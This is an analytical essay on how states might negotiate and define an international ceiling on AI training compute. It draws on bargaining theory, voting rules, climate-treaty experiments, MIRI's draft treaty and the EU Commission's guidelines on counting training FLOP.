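Understatement is harder to expose by counting chips, because having them does not prove that a state plans to use them for a single run. A state could make a claim of modest plans more believable by leasing its chips to others on long contracts or by accepting a low ceiling. If the treaty is enforceable, a state that lies to get a low ceiling has to drop its larger run, so the lie is useful only if the state wanted that ceiling or expected to cheat.

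*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty could come from audits or the expense of faking evidence. Almost every speaker still exaggerates, but the listener knows this and adjusts, so a speaker who told the truth would seem to have a smaller plan than it really had.

Suppose an error in the report harms the state as much as an equal error in the ceiling. By Kartik's method, a state planning 0.5 would claim about 0.6, and the body would correctly infer 0.5. In FLOP, the state claims about 1.6 × 10^27 when it plans 10^27. It exaggerates despite the penalty because an honest claim would get it a lower ceiling. States planning more than about 0.86 all claim the maximum, so the body cannot tell them apart.

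Even so, the average state does better than it did when lying carried no penalty. Its loss, including the penalty, is about 0.02, half what it was with two vague messages. A stronger penalty would reduce the exaggeration further.

Real speakers may also be more honest than the theory predicts. Kartik cites experiments in which people revealed more information than they would have if they had cared only about the payoffs. He also cites studies of stock analysts, who tended to inflate their recommendations of companies that did business with their firms. A government negotiating over a strategic technology is probably more like the analysts than the volunteers.

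A treaty could penalise lies by comparing each state's claims with the runs its developers later carried out. But honest forecasts are often wrong. If forecast errors have the standard deviation used earlier, 0.3 in powers of ten, an honest forecast would be at least 1.6 times the actual run about a quarter of the time. An auditor could not tell one such error from a deliberate exaggeration of the same size. Repeated errors in the same direction would be more suspicious, but the parties might have to wait years for enough cases.

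Costly signals can also be dangerous. Fearon points out that states may have to run a real risk of war to prove their resolve. Similarly, a state that buys chips to prove its training plans are real becomes more able to carry them out, and its rival may buy more chips in response. Talks about limiting training could then leave both states with more computing power than they would have had without the talks.

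### What developers tell their own governments

A government may unknowingly report inflated training plans. Its estimate depends on what developers tell it, and they would usually prefer a limit that leaves room to train more than they currently plan. A developer might also exaggerate its plans to win subsidies or faster access to electricity. These motives are plausible, but there is no evidence yet of how developers would behave in talks over a training limit.

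Crawford and Sobel's model also applies between a developer and its own government. If the developer wants a ceiling 0.1 higher than the government would choose, the government can learn only whether the developer's plan is small or large. After hearing "large", its estimate would still typically be off by a factor of about 2.5, so its negotiators would not know the plan they were supposed to hide from the other side.

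Exaggerations can also compound. If a developer overstates its plan by a factor of 1.6, and a government that trusts this figure inflates it by the same factor, the government will present a figure about 2.5 times the real plan in negotiations. A rival that discovered the gap would probably blame the government for all of it.

Not every developer would push for a high limit. A smaller company, like a trailing state, might prefer a limit at the level of its own planned training. Others might understate their plans to avoid regulation at home. A government that consulted only the largest developer would miss these differences.

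Governments can check their own companies more easily than they can check foreign states. They can demand contracts and internal budgets, punish executives who lie, and question two parties separately. Wolitzky shows that when both parties know the truth and the questioner can respond to conflicting answers in a way both would dislike, each has a reason to be honest if it expects the other to be.

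A government might therefore ask a developer and its computing supplier how large the next run will be, and threaten to delay approval if their answers differ. This would work less well if the two companies agreed on an answer beforehand. Both would have a reason to, since a higher ceiling lets the developer train larger models and the supplier sell more computing.

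## How negotiating rules turn rival proposals into one limit

States would want different ceilings even if they all told the truth about their training plans. The ceiling they end up with depends partly on the negotiating rules, such as who can refuse, who makes the last offer and how the states combine competing proposals.

### When every state must agree

Treaties usually need the consent of every state they bind. Arild Underdal, a political scientist who studied fisheries talks in the North-East Atlantic, argued in 1980 that this favours reluctant states. According to his "law of the least ambitious program", when all significant parties must consent and they judge a measure only on its merits, cooperation goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

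For AI training, a lower ceiling is more ambitious, so under the law the agreed ceiling tends to be the highest one that any necessary party insists on. Suppose three states would refuse any ceiling below 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26.5 FLOP respectively. The lowest ceiling all three would sign is 10^26.5, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Underdal later added that only indispensable states have a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, took effect even though the United States had rejected it. States could probably agree on a training ceiling without a country that has no large developers, but not without the United States or China.

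The law also assumes that states do not mind how much others gain, but rivals do. This can make a state reluctant for the opposite reason, that the limit is too loose. A trailing state might reject a ceiling of 27 because it would have to admit inspectors without getting any restraint on the leader in return. If the leader refused anything lower, there would be no treaty.

Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) describes four limits to the law. One is that some organisations decide by majority. In the data it cites on environmental agreements, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules used in practice. Governments apparently often seek consensus even when they could outvote someone.

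The law also describes new agreements better than revisions of old ones. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could block their removal. A training ceiling that lasts until everyone agrees to change it would work the same way. If training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, the leading state would soon want a higher ceiling, and the state that most wanted the limit could refuse. If the ceiling instead expired every year, the leading state could veto its renewal. The expiry date could therefore matter as much as the level of the ceiling, provided that states could not easily leave the treaty.

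A state might make a different first proposal if it expected the ceiling to last. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt study bargaining in which each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, and nobody knows who will later have the power to propose or veto changes. If the future proposer and vetoer are likely to be on the same side, whether for or against reform, the current proposer pushes policy less far than it could. Otherwise, it pushes policy as far as it can.

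Unanimity can even protect the more ambitious option. At a European Union conference in 1996–97, a group of governments led by Britain proposed restricting the powers of the European Court of Justice. Keeping the existing rules was the more ambitious option, and it prevailed because the British plan needed everyone's consent.

The order of votes can matter too. Suppose state A prefers a ceiling of 26 and state B prefers 25, but each would accept either rather than have no treaty. Each state then wants its own proposal to come last. If they vote on 25 first, A can safely veto it, because B will then accept 26. Likewise, B can veto 26 and get 25 if they vote on 26 first.

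### What happens if the talks fail

The better a state's no-agreement outcome (what it expects if the talks fail), the stronger its veto. In the two-state model, the leading state A plans a run of 27 and the trailing state B plans 26. Suppose d is 1.2, so each state fears its rival's training more than it values its own.

If B would stay at 26 without a treaty, A gets 27 − 1.2 × 26 = −4.2 when the talks fail. A would get −4.8 under a ceiling of 24 and −5.2 under a ceiling of 26, so it refuses any ceiling below 27. If B would reach 27 without a treaty, A gets 27 − 1.2 × 27 = −5.4 when the talks fail and would accept even a ceiling of 24.

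A could not be sure what B would do. It would accept a ceiling of 24 if it thought B had at least a 50% chance of reaching 27, but it would need a chance of at least 67% to accept 25 and 83% to accept 26. Between 50% and 67%, A would accept the strictest ceiling, 24, and refuse the compromises of 25 and 26, because its preferences have two peaks.

B therefore has a reason to convince A that B would train more without a treaty, and A has a reason to keep B short of chips so that B could not train more.

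### Who makes the last offer and who can wait

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) analyses a proposer who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The other side compares the offer only with what happens if it refuses, so the proposer can ask for almost anything that leaves the other side slightly better off than refusing.

Suppose ceilings are expressed as powers of ten, and one state's ideal is 25 while another's is 27. Each judges a ceiling by its distance from its ideal, and having no treaty is as bad for both as a ceiling of 28. The state that wants 27 would accept anything from 26 to 28, so the state that wants 25 proposes 26 if it makes the final offer. If the state that wants 27 makes the final offer, it proposes 27 and the other accepts, so the ceiling is ten times higher.

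The worse the outcome without an agreement, the more power the proposer has. If having no treaty were as bad as a ceiling of 29, the state that wants 27 would accept a ceiling as low as 25.

School budgets in Oregon offer some evidence for this. Before 1987, if voters rejected a district's proposed budget, spending could fall to very little or even zero. From 1987 to 1990, it could not fall below the previous year's amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this floor sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with something worse. A state with a tolerable alternative to a proposed ceiling should likewise be harder to pressure, although governments are not voters.

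In talks between governments, a state that dislikes an offer can usually make another. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model covers this case. Two parties take turns making offers, and each values a deal less the later it comes. If delay reduces the value of a deal to a fraction x for the party that offers first and y for the other, the first party's share is:

(1 − y) / (1 − xy)

Suppose the two states are bargaining over a ceiling between 25 and 27, and neither gets anything until they agree. If a deal one round later is worth 90% as much to both, and the state that wants 27 offers first, that state gets 53% of the distance and the ceiling is about 26.1. If its rival is less patient and values a later deal at only 80%, the state that wants 27 gets 71% and the ceiling is about 26.4. If the impatient rival offers first, the ceiling is still about 26.3.

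A leading state that can keep training during the talks loses little by waiting. A trailing state might also be patient if it expects to catch up. A government that fears an imminent catastrophe would probably be the impatient party, so the state that most wants a low ceiling could be in the weakest position to get one. Delay would also make the proposals outdated, because the largest training runs would keep growing.

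### Three ways to combine proposals

The states could agree in advance on a rule for combining their proposals instead of haggling. Suppose A, B and a third state, C, have ideal ceilings of 27, 26 and 25, and each prefers ceilings closer to its ideal.

| Rule | Ceiling if all three are honest | Ceiling if A claims 30 | Who gains by lying if the others are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 26 | 27 | A and C |
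| Median | 26 | 26 | Nobody |
| Highest proposal | 27 | 30 | Nobody |

Averaging rewards exaggeration, even though it seems fair. If A claims 30, the average rises to 27, which is what A wants. C could respond by claiming less than 25, and B would also have to adjust. If the rules allow only claims between 24 and 30, A claims 30 and B and C both claim 24. The average is again 26, although no state has claimed the limit it wants. If the rules allowed claims up to 33, A would claim 33 and get 27.

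The states would also have to decide whether to average the exponents or the FLOP totals. Averaging the three exponents gives 26, or a limit of 10^26 FLOP, while averaging the three totals gives about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly four times as much. The median and the highest proposal are the same on either scale.

If the ceiling is the median claim, A gains nothing by claiming 30, because B's 26 is still in the middle. A could move the median only by claiming less than 26, which would lower the ceiling further below its ideal. Likewise, C could only raise the median, which would push the ceiling further above its ideal.

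The economist Duncan Black showed that the median also wins a majority vote against any alternative if preferences are single-peaked. Here B and C would vote for 26 over 27, and A and B would vote for 26 over 25. Weitzman (2017), in *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, adds that voting on a single number avoids the problem, identified by Kenneth Arrow, that no consistent method exists for making group decisions that involve several dimensions. If the states voted on the ceiling, exemptions and inspections together, they might find no package with a stable majority.

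Taking the highest proposal gives a ceiling of 27 and removes the gain from lying, since A already gets its ideal ceiling and the others could only move the ceiling further from theirs. This rule resembles Underdal's law, because no state has to accept a lower ceiling than it proposed. But if every state wants a ceiling at or slightly above its own plan, the highest proposal will be at or above every state's plan, and no state will have to train less than it planned.

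Suppose each state reports only its ideal ceiling and has single-peaked preferences. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that any rule that treats the states alike and never rewards lying must then take the median of their reports and some fixed numbers chosen in advance. With three states, adding two very high fixed numbers makes the median equal to the highest reported ceiling.

Moulin's result is useful when only two states are negotiating, since there is no middle proposal to choose. The states could agree on a default of 26 and take the median of the default and their two proposals. If one proposes 27 and the other 25, the ceiling is 26. If they propose 27 and 28, the ceiling is 27, because both want to raise the default and the rule raises it only as far as the more cautious state wants. Neither state can gain by lying about the ceiling it wants, but they still have to agree on the default.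 That might be easier if they chose it before they knew their own plans.

### When honest proposals stop being the best choice

Black's and Moulin's results can fail if even one state has two-peaked preferences. At d = 1.2, A ranks 27 first, 24 second and 26 last. Suppose B ranks the same ceilings 26, 27, 24, while C ranks them 24, 26, 27. A and B would vote for 27 over 24, A and C for 24 over 26, and B and C for 26 over 27. Every ceiling loses to another, so if everyone votes honestly, whichever enters the voting last will win.

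Choosing the median no longer encourages honest reporting either. If all three states report their favourites, the median is 26, which A likes least. If A reports 24 instead of its true favourite, 27, the median falls to 24, which A prefers to 26.

A state can also gain by lying when the highest proposal wins. At d = 2, A likes 24 best but prefers 27 to 26. If another state proposes 26, A does better by proposing 27.

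Proposals can also reveal training plans. Under the median rule, A, the leading state, can't get a better ceiling by lying about its ideal of 27, but lying may not hurt it either. A could claim 30 to hide its plan, and the ceiling would stay at 26. The lie would hurt A only if another state unexpectedly wanted a ceiling above 27. If the highest proposal wins instead, the ceiling won't restrict A's plans, but it will reveal them to everyone because A's number becomes the ceiling.

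The rules also assume that the states will accept the result. If the median is 26 and A would do better without a treaty than with that ceiling, A can leave. A credible threat to leave would bring back the veto that the median was supposed to replace. To prevent this, the states would need to commit to the rule before they saw the proposals, and a leading state that expected to lose would have little reason to do so.

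### Experiments with a common commitment

Experimental evidence suggests that negotiating one number for everyone can work better than negotiating several. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had 500 people play a game in groups of four in a Munich laboratory. Each player received some money and could invest part of it in a shared project. Each unit invested returned 0.4 to 0.8 units to every player, depending on the player's type, so investing alone lost money, but everyone did better if all four invested.

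Before investing, players chose whether to join a three-minute negotiation. In some groups, each participant committed only to their own investment, roughly as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. In others, participants had to agree unanimously on a separate investment for each of them. The remaining groups negotiated a single minimum investment for all participants, and the lowest proposal became binding.

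The table gives average investment as a share of the level that was best for the group. In most versions, the players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project.

| What participants negotiated | Share who joined, with enforcement | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement | Investment with enforcement and identical players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
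| Their own commitments | 83% | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| A separate number for each participant | 88% | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| One minimum for all participants | 82% | 83% | 52% | 57% |

Groups that negotiated separate numbers reached an agreement only 43% of the time. Those that did committed to 87% of the best level on average, so the main problem was reaching a deal. When players were identical, equal investment was an obvious solution and a single minimum no longer had an advantage. Enforcement helped most under a single minimum, where it raised investment by 31 percentage points, compared with 14 for separate numbers and 11 for individual commitments.

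The lowest-proposal rule works because the least generous participant cannot exploit the others. If that participant raises their proposal by one unit, all four invest one more unit. Even a player who gets back only 0.4 from each unit invested receives 1.6 for the 1 they put in. Their best choice is therefore to propose the minimum they would like everyone to follow.

With only two players, the same player would get back 0.8 for each unit and so would propose zero. Similarly, in the two-state model, when both states give up one unit of training, each loses a and gains d, so each benefits only if d is greater than a. An agreement between just the United States and China might therefore lack the incentive that made the four-player groups succeed.

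The lowest minimum investment is the least demanding proposal, so its equivalent for AI training is the highest ceiling. In the experiment, adopting the least demanding proposal hurt the group little because the players wanted similar things. With all four participating, two types of player did best with a minimum of 85 and the other two with a minimum of 75, which was also best for the group. The ceilings in published treaty drafts alone differ by a factor of a thousand. If governments differed as much, the least demanding proposal might not restrict anyone's plans.

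The minimum investment in the experiment was also the same for every participant. A common training ceiling restricts the leading state much more than the others, and may not restrict a trailing state at all.

Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that changing the rules would not automatically produce more cooperation outside the laboratory, and that the number of parties might affect the results. They also recognise that if 192 countries had to accept the lowest proposal, some would block any serious climate policy. They suggest starting with a few major countries and using trade penalties and financial support to bring in the rest. Similarly, a few states with large AI developers might agree on a limit first and then press others to join.

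### The case for one number

Weitzman argues on theoretical grounds that countries should negotiate one number, a minimum price that every country would charge for carbon emissions. If countries negotiate separate emissions limits, each wants a generous limit for itself. With a common price, a country that argues for a lower price is also arguing to let everyone else pollute more. Its wish to save money therefore pulls against its wish for others to cut emissions. Weitzman calls this a "countervailing force".

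A common training ceiling limits a quantity, but it has some of the same advantage because a state cannot raise the ceiling for its own developers without raising it for its rival's. That advantage disappears when the ceiling is between the two states' plans. Lowering it from 27 to 26 would take a unit of training from A and nothing from B, so B would have no reason not to push for the lower ceiling.

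Weitzman (2015), in *Voting on Prices vs. Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly*, also considers a vote on total world emissions, which countries would then divide by a formula. He expects them to struggle to agree on the formula and to care more about their own shares than the total. A treaty that divided a world total of AI computation among countries would have the same problem, but a common ceiling on each training run would avoid it.

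In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, Weitzman (2014) imagines an assembly that decides by majority, with votes weighted by population. He shows that in a simplified model, the result is close to the best one for the world if the median person's benefit from cutting emissions is close to the average person's. A majority vote does not account for how strongly anyone feels, so a state that would suffer far more than the others from too high a ceiling would get no extra weight. Weitzman calls it a heroic assumption that nations would give up enough sovereignty to be bound by such a vote.

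Simple rules differ in how they treat unequal countries. Parson and Zeckhauser (1995), in *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, argue that negotiators first look for a principle that reduces many separate obligations to one number. The most common principle in environmental agreements is an equal percentage cut. Countries tend to favour whichever principle suits them, often sincerely, and a compromise between two principles may be too arbitrary to last.

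In the two-state model, an equal percentage cut would be easier to agree on than a common ceiling. Suppose d = 1.2 and both states cut their planned runs by 90%, so that A trains at 26 and B at 25. Each loses 1 and gains 1.2, so both are better off than without a treaty. A common ceiling of 26 would leave A worse off by 1.0, so A would refuse it.

A percentage cut is weak because it needs a baseline. Each state would want to overstate its planned run, because a 90% cut from an exaggerated plan might still allow the run it actually wanted. Using past runs as the baseline would make this harder, but it would favor states that had already trained the largest models. States could adopt a common ceiling without agreeing on what each had planned.

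Parson and Zeckhauser's argument also suggests that the ceiling would be a round number. Bargaining theory may produce an exponent like 26.4, but negotiators would struggle to explain why it should not be 26.3 or 26.5. They could more easily defend a whole power of ten against small changes.

### Paying for consent

When one state gains more from a treaty than another loses, it can compensate the other and leave both better off. At d = 1.2, if B would stay at 26 without a treaty, A loses 0.6 under a ceiling of 24 and B gains 1.6. Both would benefit if B gave A something worth between 0.6 and 1.6. This assumes that the two states' payoffs are measured in a common unit and that the compensation does not affect training. Compensation in AI chips, for instance, could help the recipient train a larger model later.

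Payments cannot make every treaty acceptable to both states. At d = 0.8, A loses 1.4 from the same ceiling and B gains only 0.4, too little to compensate A. A shared danger makes a deal easier to reach. In the earlier example, A would accept a ceiling of 25 without payment only if each state's loss from the risk of catastrophe exceeded 1.2. With payment, a deal is possible once that loss exceeds 0.3.

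States can also compensate the allies of a reluctant government. In the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious party in European talks on pollution from large power plants. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments isolated Britain by compensating its partners, and it eventually made concessions. But the process was slow. Parson and Zeckhauser describe five years of twice-weekly meetings, and know of no other recent environmental negotiation that settled each country's obligations by unstructured haggling.

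A special exception can do the same while keeping a uniform rule. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals let a country count a new factory's output in its baseline if the factory met four conditions, which only one Soviet plant did. Negotiators of an AI treaty could similarly exempt any training run that had reached a certain stage by a certain date, knowing that only one state had such a run. The rule would look general, but it would reveal that state's project and might encourage other states to ask for exemptions.

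### Concessions that depend on each other

A state could offer to lower its proposed ceiling by a set amount for every reduction its rival makes. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* analyses a similar arrangement, in which countries first promise to match part of each other's emission cuts and then decide how much to cut unconditionally. If the matching promises are binding, each country has a reason to cut more because its own cuts lead the other to cut more. If both can break their promises, the promises have no effect and emissions return to their original level.

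Concessions that aren't linked may have the opposite effect. In the laboratory study *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, high and low emitters both tended to demand more emissions for themselves as the other type conceded more. Allowing agreements between small groups widened the gap between the two types' demands. But the study also found that early unconditional cooperation by high emitters was important for meeting the common target efficiently. A leading state that waited for a perfectly matched concession might therefore also hold up a deal.

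Linking a training ceiling to other issues gives negotiators more to bargain with. A leading state might accept a lower ceiling in return for stronger inspections, while a trailing state might want access to chips in return for agreeing to the ceiling. But a trade dispute could then end the agreement on the ceiling as well.

### Leaving the number to an independent body

States that could not agree on a limit might still agree on who should set it. An independent body could respond to new evidence about dangerous models without renegotiating the treaty, and a government might accept the body's limit more readily than a rival's. The body would still depend partly on what states told it about their plans, and they would have the same reasons to mislead it.

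The body's voting rules could also restore a veto. In the early 1990s, the United States held about 17% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, enough to block decisions that needed an 85% majority. If a technical committee needed a similar majority to change the ceiling, the largest AI powers could have the same control they would have had in ordinary treaty talks.

Governments might also worry that a body would go further than they intended. The European Court of Justice had already strengthened individuals' ability to enforce European law in national courts when Britain and other governments tried to restrain it. They needed unanimous support to do so and could not get it.

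A narrow mandate would reduce this risk. If A would leave the treaty when the ceiling fell below 26 and C would leave when it rose above 27, the states could let the body choose any number in between. But if the body raised the ceiling to keep pace with fivefold yearly growth, the ceiling would go from 26 to 27 in about 17 months, and the states would have to negotiate again.

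## What counts toward the limit

Two states that have agreed on a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP still have to agree on which FLOP count toward it. If the treaty leaves out enough of the computation, a state can accept a limit below its planned run and still carry out the run.

There is no standard definition of training computation for negotiators to borrow. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates usually cover only the final run of initial training, leaving out test runs and any later training.

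### One plan, several totals

Suppose a state plans to use 6 × 10^26 FLOP for a model's initial training, when the model learns from a huge collection of text. The state then plans to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning, when the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, so the model exceeds a limit of 10^27 if both stages count but stays well below it if only the first does.

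For X, leaving out the second stage is as good as raising a limit on the total to about 1.8 × 10^27. X could ask for that higher limit with everything counted, then accept 10^27 in exchange for the narrower definition. It would appear to have given up 45% of its limit without having to change its plan. A rival that inferred X's plan from the lower number would underestimate it.

State Y plans 9 × 10^26 FLOP of initial training and only 0.5 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning, but it first has an existing model write some of the training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters would use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to write 100 trillion tokens.

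| What counts | X's total | Y's total | Who can train as planned under 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 6 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | Both |
| Initial training and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^27 | 9.5 × 10^26 | Y |
| Initial training and generated text | 6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | X |
| All three | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.15 × 10^27 | Neither |

Each state has a definition of what counts that restrains only its rival, and each could defend its definition on principle. Y can argue that reinforcement learning should count because it changes the model as surely as initial training does. X can argue that generating training text with a model should count because the text is another way of putting computation into the next model.

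States X and Y might compromise by counting everything or by counting only initial training. In the two-state payoff formula with a = 1, X prefers to count everything once d exceeds about 0.7. Y would have to cut more, so it prefers to count everything only once d exceeds about 1.5.

A narrow definition that left out reinforcement learning would also give Y's developers a reason to do more of it, and the limit would restrain both states less over time.

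How much this matters depends on how much computation developers use after initial training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes later improvements as needing far less computation than initial training, but that description is dated, and the European Commission expects the computation used to modify models to grow. Neither source measures the split in current models, so X's nearly even split is only an illustration. Even a small amount of later computation can matter, because many improvements raise a model's abilities as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

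### How two texts count

MIRI's draft treaty and European Union guidance differ on what to count. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, take on extra safety duties when a model's training uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate that total. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

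| Question | MIRI's draft treaty | European Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Training after the initial stage | Separate limit of 10^23 FLOP | Part of the model's total |
| Generating training data | Not in the definition of a training run | Part of the total, unless the data are public |
| Several runs on one model | A limit for each run | One total for all work by the same developer |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | 16-bit equivalent or actual operations, whichever is higher | Every operation counts equally |
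| Purpose | Possible exemptions, such as for medical technology | No duties for models that can do only narrow tasks |
| Models from before the rules | Free to use, but with a limit on further training | Extra time to comply |

Scher and colleagues set the separate limit mainly because of models that developers trained before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, the draft's strict ceiling. Anyone can download many of them, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of an older model as later training, which must stay below a tenth of the main ceiling.

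If a treaty kept that ratio with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the limit on later training would be 10^26. Y would comply, but X's reinforcement learning would be five times the limit. X might get around the limit by reordering its training. MIRI's definition of initial training includes any reinforcement learning that comes before the model is adapted to a particular task or field. If X could move 4 × 10^26 FLOP of its reinforcement learning into that stage, it would use exactly 10^27 in the first stage and 10^26 in the second, exceeding neither limit. Inspectors would have to judge whether the earlier work was really adaptation.

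The Commission avoids this problem by adding the stages together. Its general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count.

Generated data that anyone can access do not count either, because developers may be unable to distinguish them from other public data. If a treaty included the same exception, Y could cut its counted total from 1.15 × 10^27 to 9.5 × 10^26 by publishing its generated text before using it. This would give X access to the text, which Y might accept.

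### Linked runs and older models

The articles on definitions and training in MIRI's draft set a limit for each run but give no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Under the scaled-up limits, X could try to divide its reinforcement learning into six runs, each below 10^26. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22, so either side could refuse. X's plan would then depend on the inspectors' judgment rather than on the agreed limit.

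The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model. If a developer merges two models, the training of both counts. These rules would stop X from dividing its run or training two halves separately and combining them.

A different company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is 2 × 10^26. X could have three companies carry out its reinforcement learning in turn, using 2, 2 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and none would exceed the threshold. The one-third rule determines who has legal duties, so a treaty that used it would also need a rule for adding up work by different companies. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would instead have used a fixed amount, treating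 a large model as new after 3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training.

Developers can also train a new model to imitate an older one, a method called distillation. The Commission does not count the older model's training. In treaty talks, a leading state that already had a very large model would favour this rule, because its developers could keep distilling that model under a low ceiling. A trailing state would want the older training to count. But if the older model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that training would take up half of a 10^27 FLOP ceiling for every model that imitated it, however small the new run was.

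### Lower-precision arithmetic

AI chips can store each number in 16 bits or fewer, and using fewer bits is less precise but usually faster. If a treaty counted each 16-bit operation as one and scaled other operations by their number of bits, each 8-bit operation would count as half. X could then do all its training in 8-bit arithmetic and report 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^27.

Neither the Commission's text nor MIRI's rule lets a state count an 8-bit operation as less than one operation. The Commission ignores precision, while MIRI's rule uses the raw count or the count adjusted for precision, whichever is higher. The two differ for 32-bit arithmetic, where proportional conversion under MIRI's rule would double the total. A state whose chips and engineers handled 8-bit arithmetic well would want 8-bit operations to count for less, and could argue that a less precise operation contributes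 less to training. Its rival would prefer the Commission's simpler count.

### Exemptions and starting dates

A state can also protect a planned run by getting an exemption for the run's purpose. In Scher and colleagues' version of the treaty, the head of its technical body could exempt any activity judged safe, but the United States or China could veto the exemption. The two might therefore agree not to veto each other's exemptions.

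Purpose is hard to verify, since a model trained for medicine might be good at many other things. The Commission instead looks at what the model can do. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the level at which a model usually counts as general-purpose. Under this test, regulators don't have to rely on the developer's stated purpose, but they may have to wait until after training to find out what the model can do.

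A model's purpose can also justify a lower limit. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. A state with a large biotechnology programme might resist a lower limit for biological models even if it did not object to the general limit.

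The starting date can matter as much as the definition. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 174 days for X's initial training. If the limit took effect six months after signing, X could finish that stage before then. A treaty that counted only computation after that date would let X complete its plan, while one with MIRI's ratio would block the reinforcement learning. The parties would also have to decide whether the applicable rules depended on when training started, when it ended or when the model was released.

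A long delay before the limit takes effect would encourage developers to train as much as possible before then. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, postponing the limit by a year would let developers finish runs about five times larger before it applied.

Europe also gave existing general-purpose models more time to comply. Duties for new models began in August 2025, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give models already on the market until August 2027.

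Governments can postpone a law's deadlines after passing it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes how the EU postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 or August 2028. Systems already in use by then generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. These duties do not concern training computation, but postponing a training limit could help a state in the same way as raising it.

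### Would stricter rules close the gaps?

Negotiators could agree on detailed counting rules before discussing the limit itself. This would remove the easiest tricks, and the Commission's guidelines show that officials can write such rules. But the Commission considers it infeasible to list everything that should count, because methods vary widely and change quickly. It also lets developers report estimates that they judge accurate to within 30%. X could report 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP when its actual total was 1.1 × 10^27 and still be within that margin.

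A treaty would need a narrower margin, and inspectors would need more detailed records to check it. To tell a failed experiment from useful data generation, for example, they would have to learn what the developer did with the output. That could expose the training methods a state most wanted to protect.

Counting compute broadly also does less harm under the EU's rules than it would under a treaty that bans runs above a limit. In the EU, crossing 10^25 FLOP brings extra duties, and the developer can argue that its model should be exempt from them. Under a ban, counting too much would stop the run. The Commission also wrote its guidelines alone, after a public consultation, so they are weak evidence of what two rivals would accept.

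Even so, the Commission raised the figure it uses to help identify general-purpose models from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft to 10^23 in the final guidelines (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). It explained that some of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profits, and so did not represent the models it wanted to cover. Rival states could likewise argue over which models to use as examples.

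Rules can also become outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. In a treaty, a state that benefited from an outdated definition might be able to veto a correction.

Several linked limits would be harder to evade than one. A cap on total computation, combined with a lower cap on later training, would stop X from evading the limit by moving its reinforcement learning forward. But inspectors would have to measure each stage, and the lower cap would be easier to break in secret. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Those chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so they could reach the lower cap in ten weeks but would need about two years to reach the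 cap on total computation.

Inspectors might not know where to look, either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

With more limits, states would also have more numbers to negotiate. X would press for a high cap on later training and Y for a high cap on initial training. They might trade, each conceding on the cap it cared about less. But voting would no longer be as simple as choosing the median of one set of numbers, and a concession on one cap could cancel out a concession on the other.

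Capability tests would address the danger more directly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using computation as a filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. In the EU, the Commission can similarly impose the extra duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP if it matches the most advanced models in capability or impact. Under such a rule, a state would gain less by keeping its counted total just under the limit.

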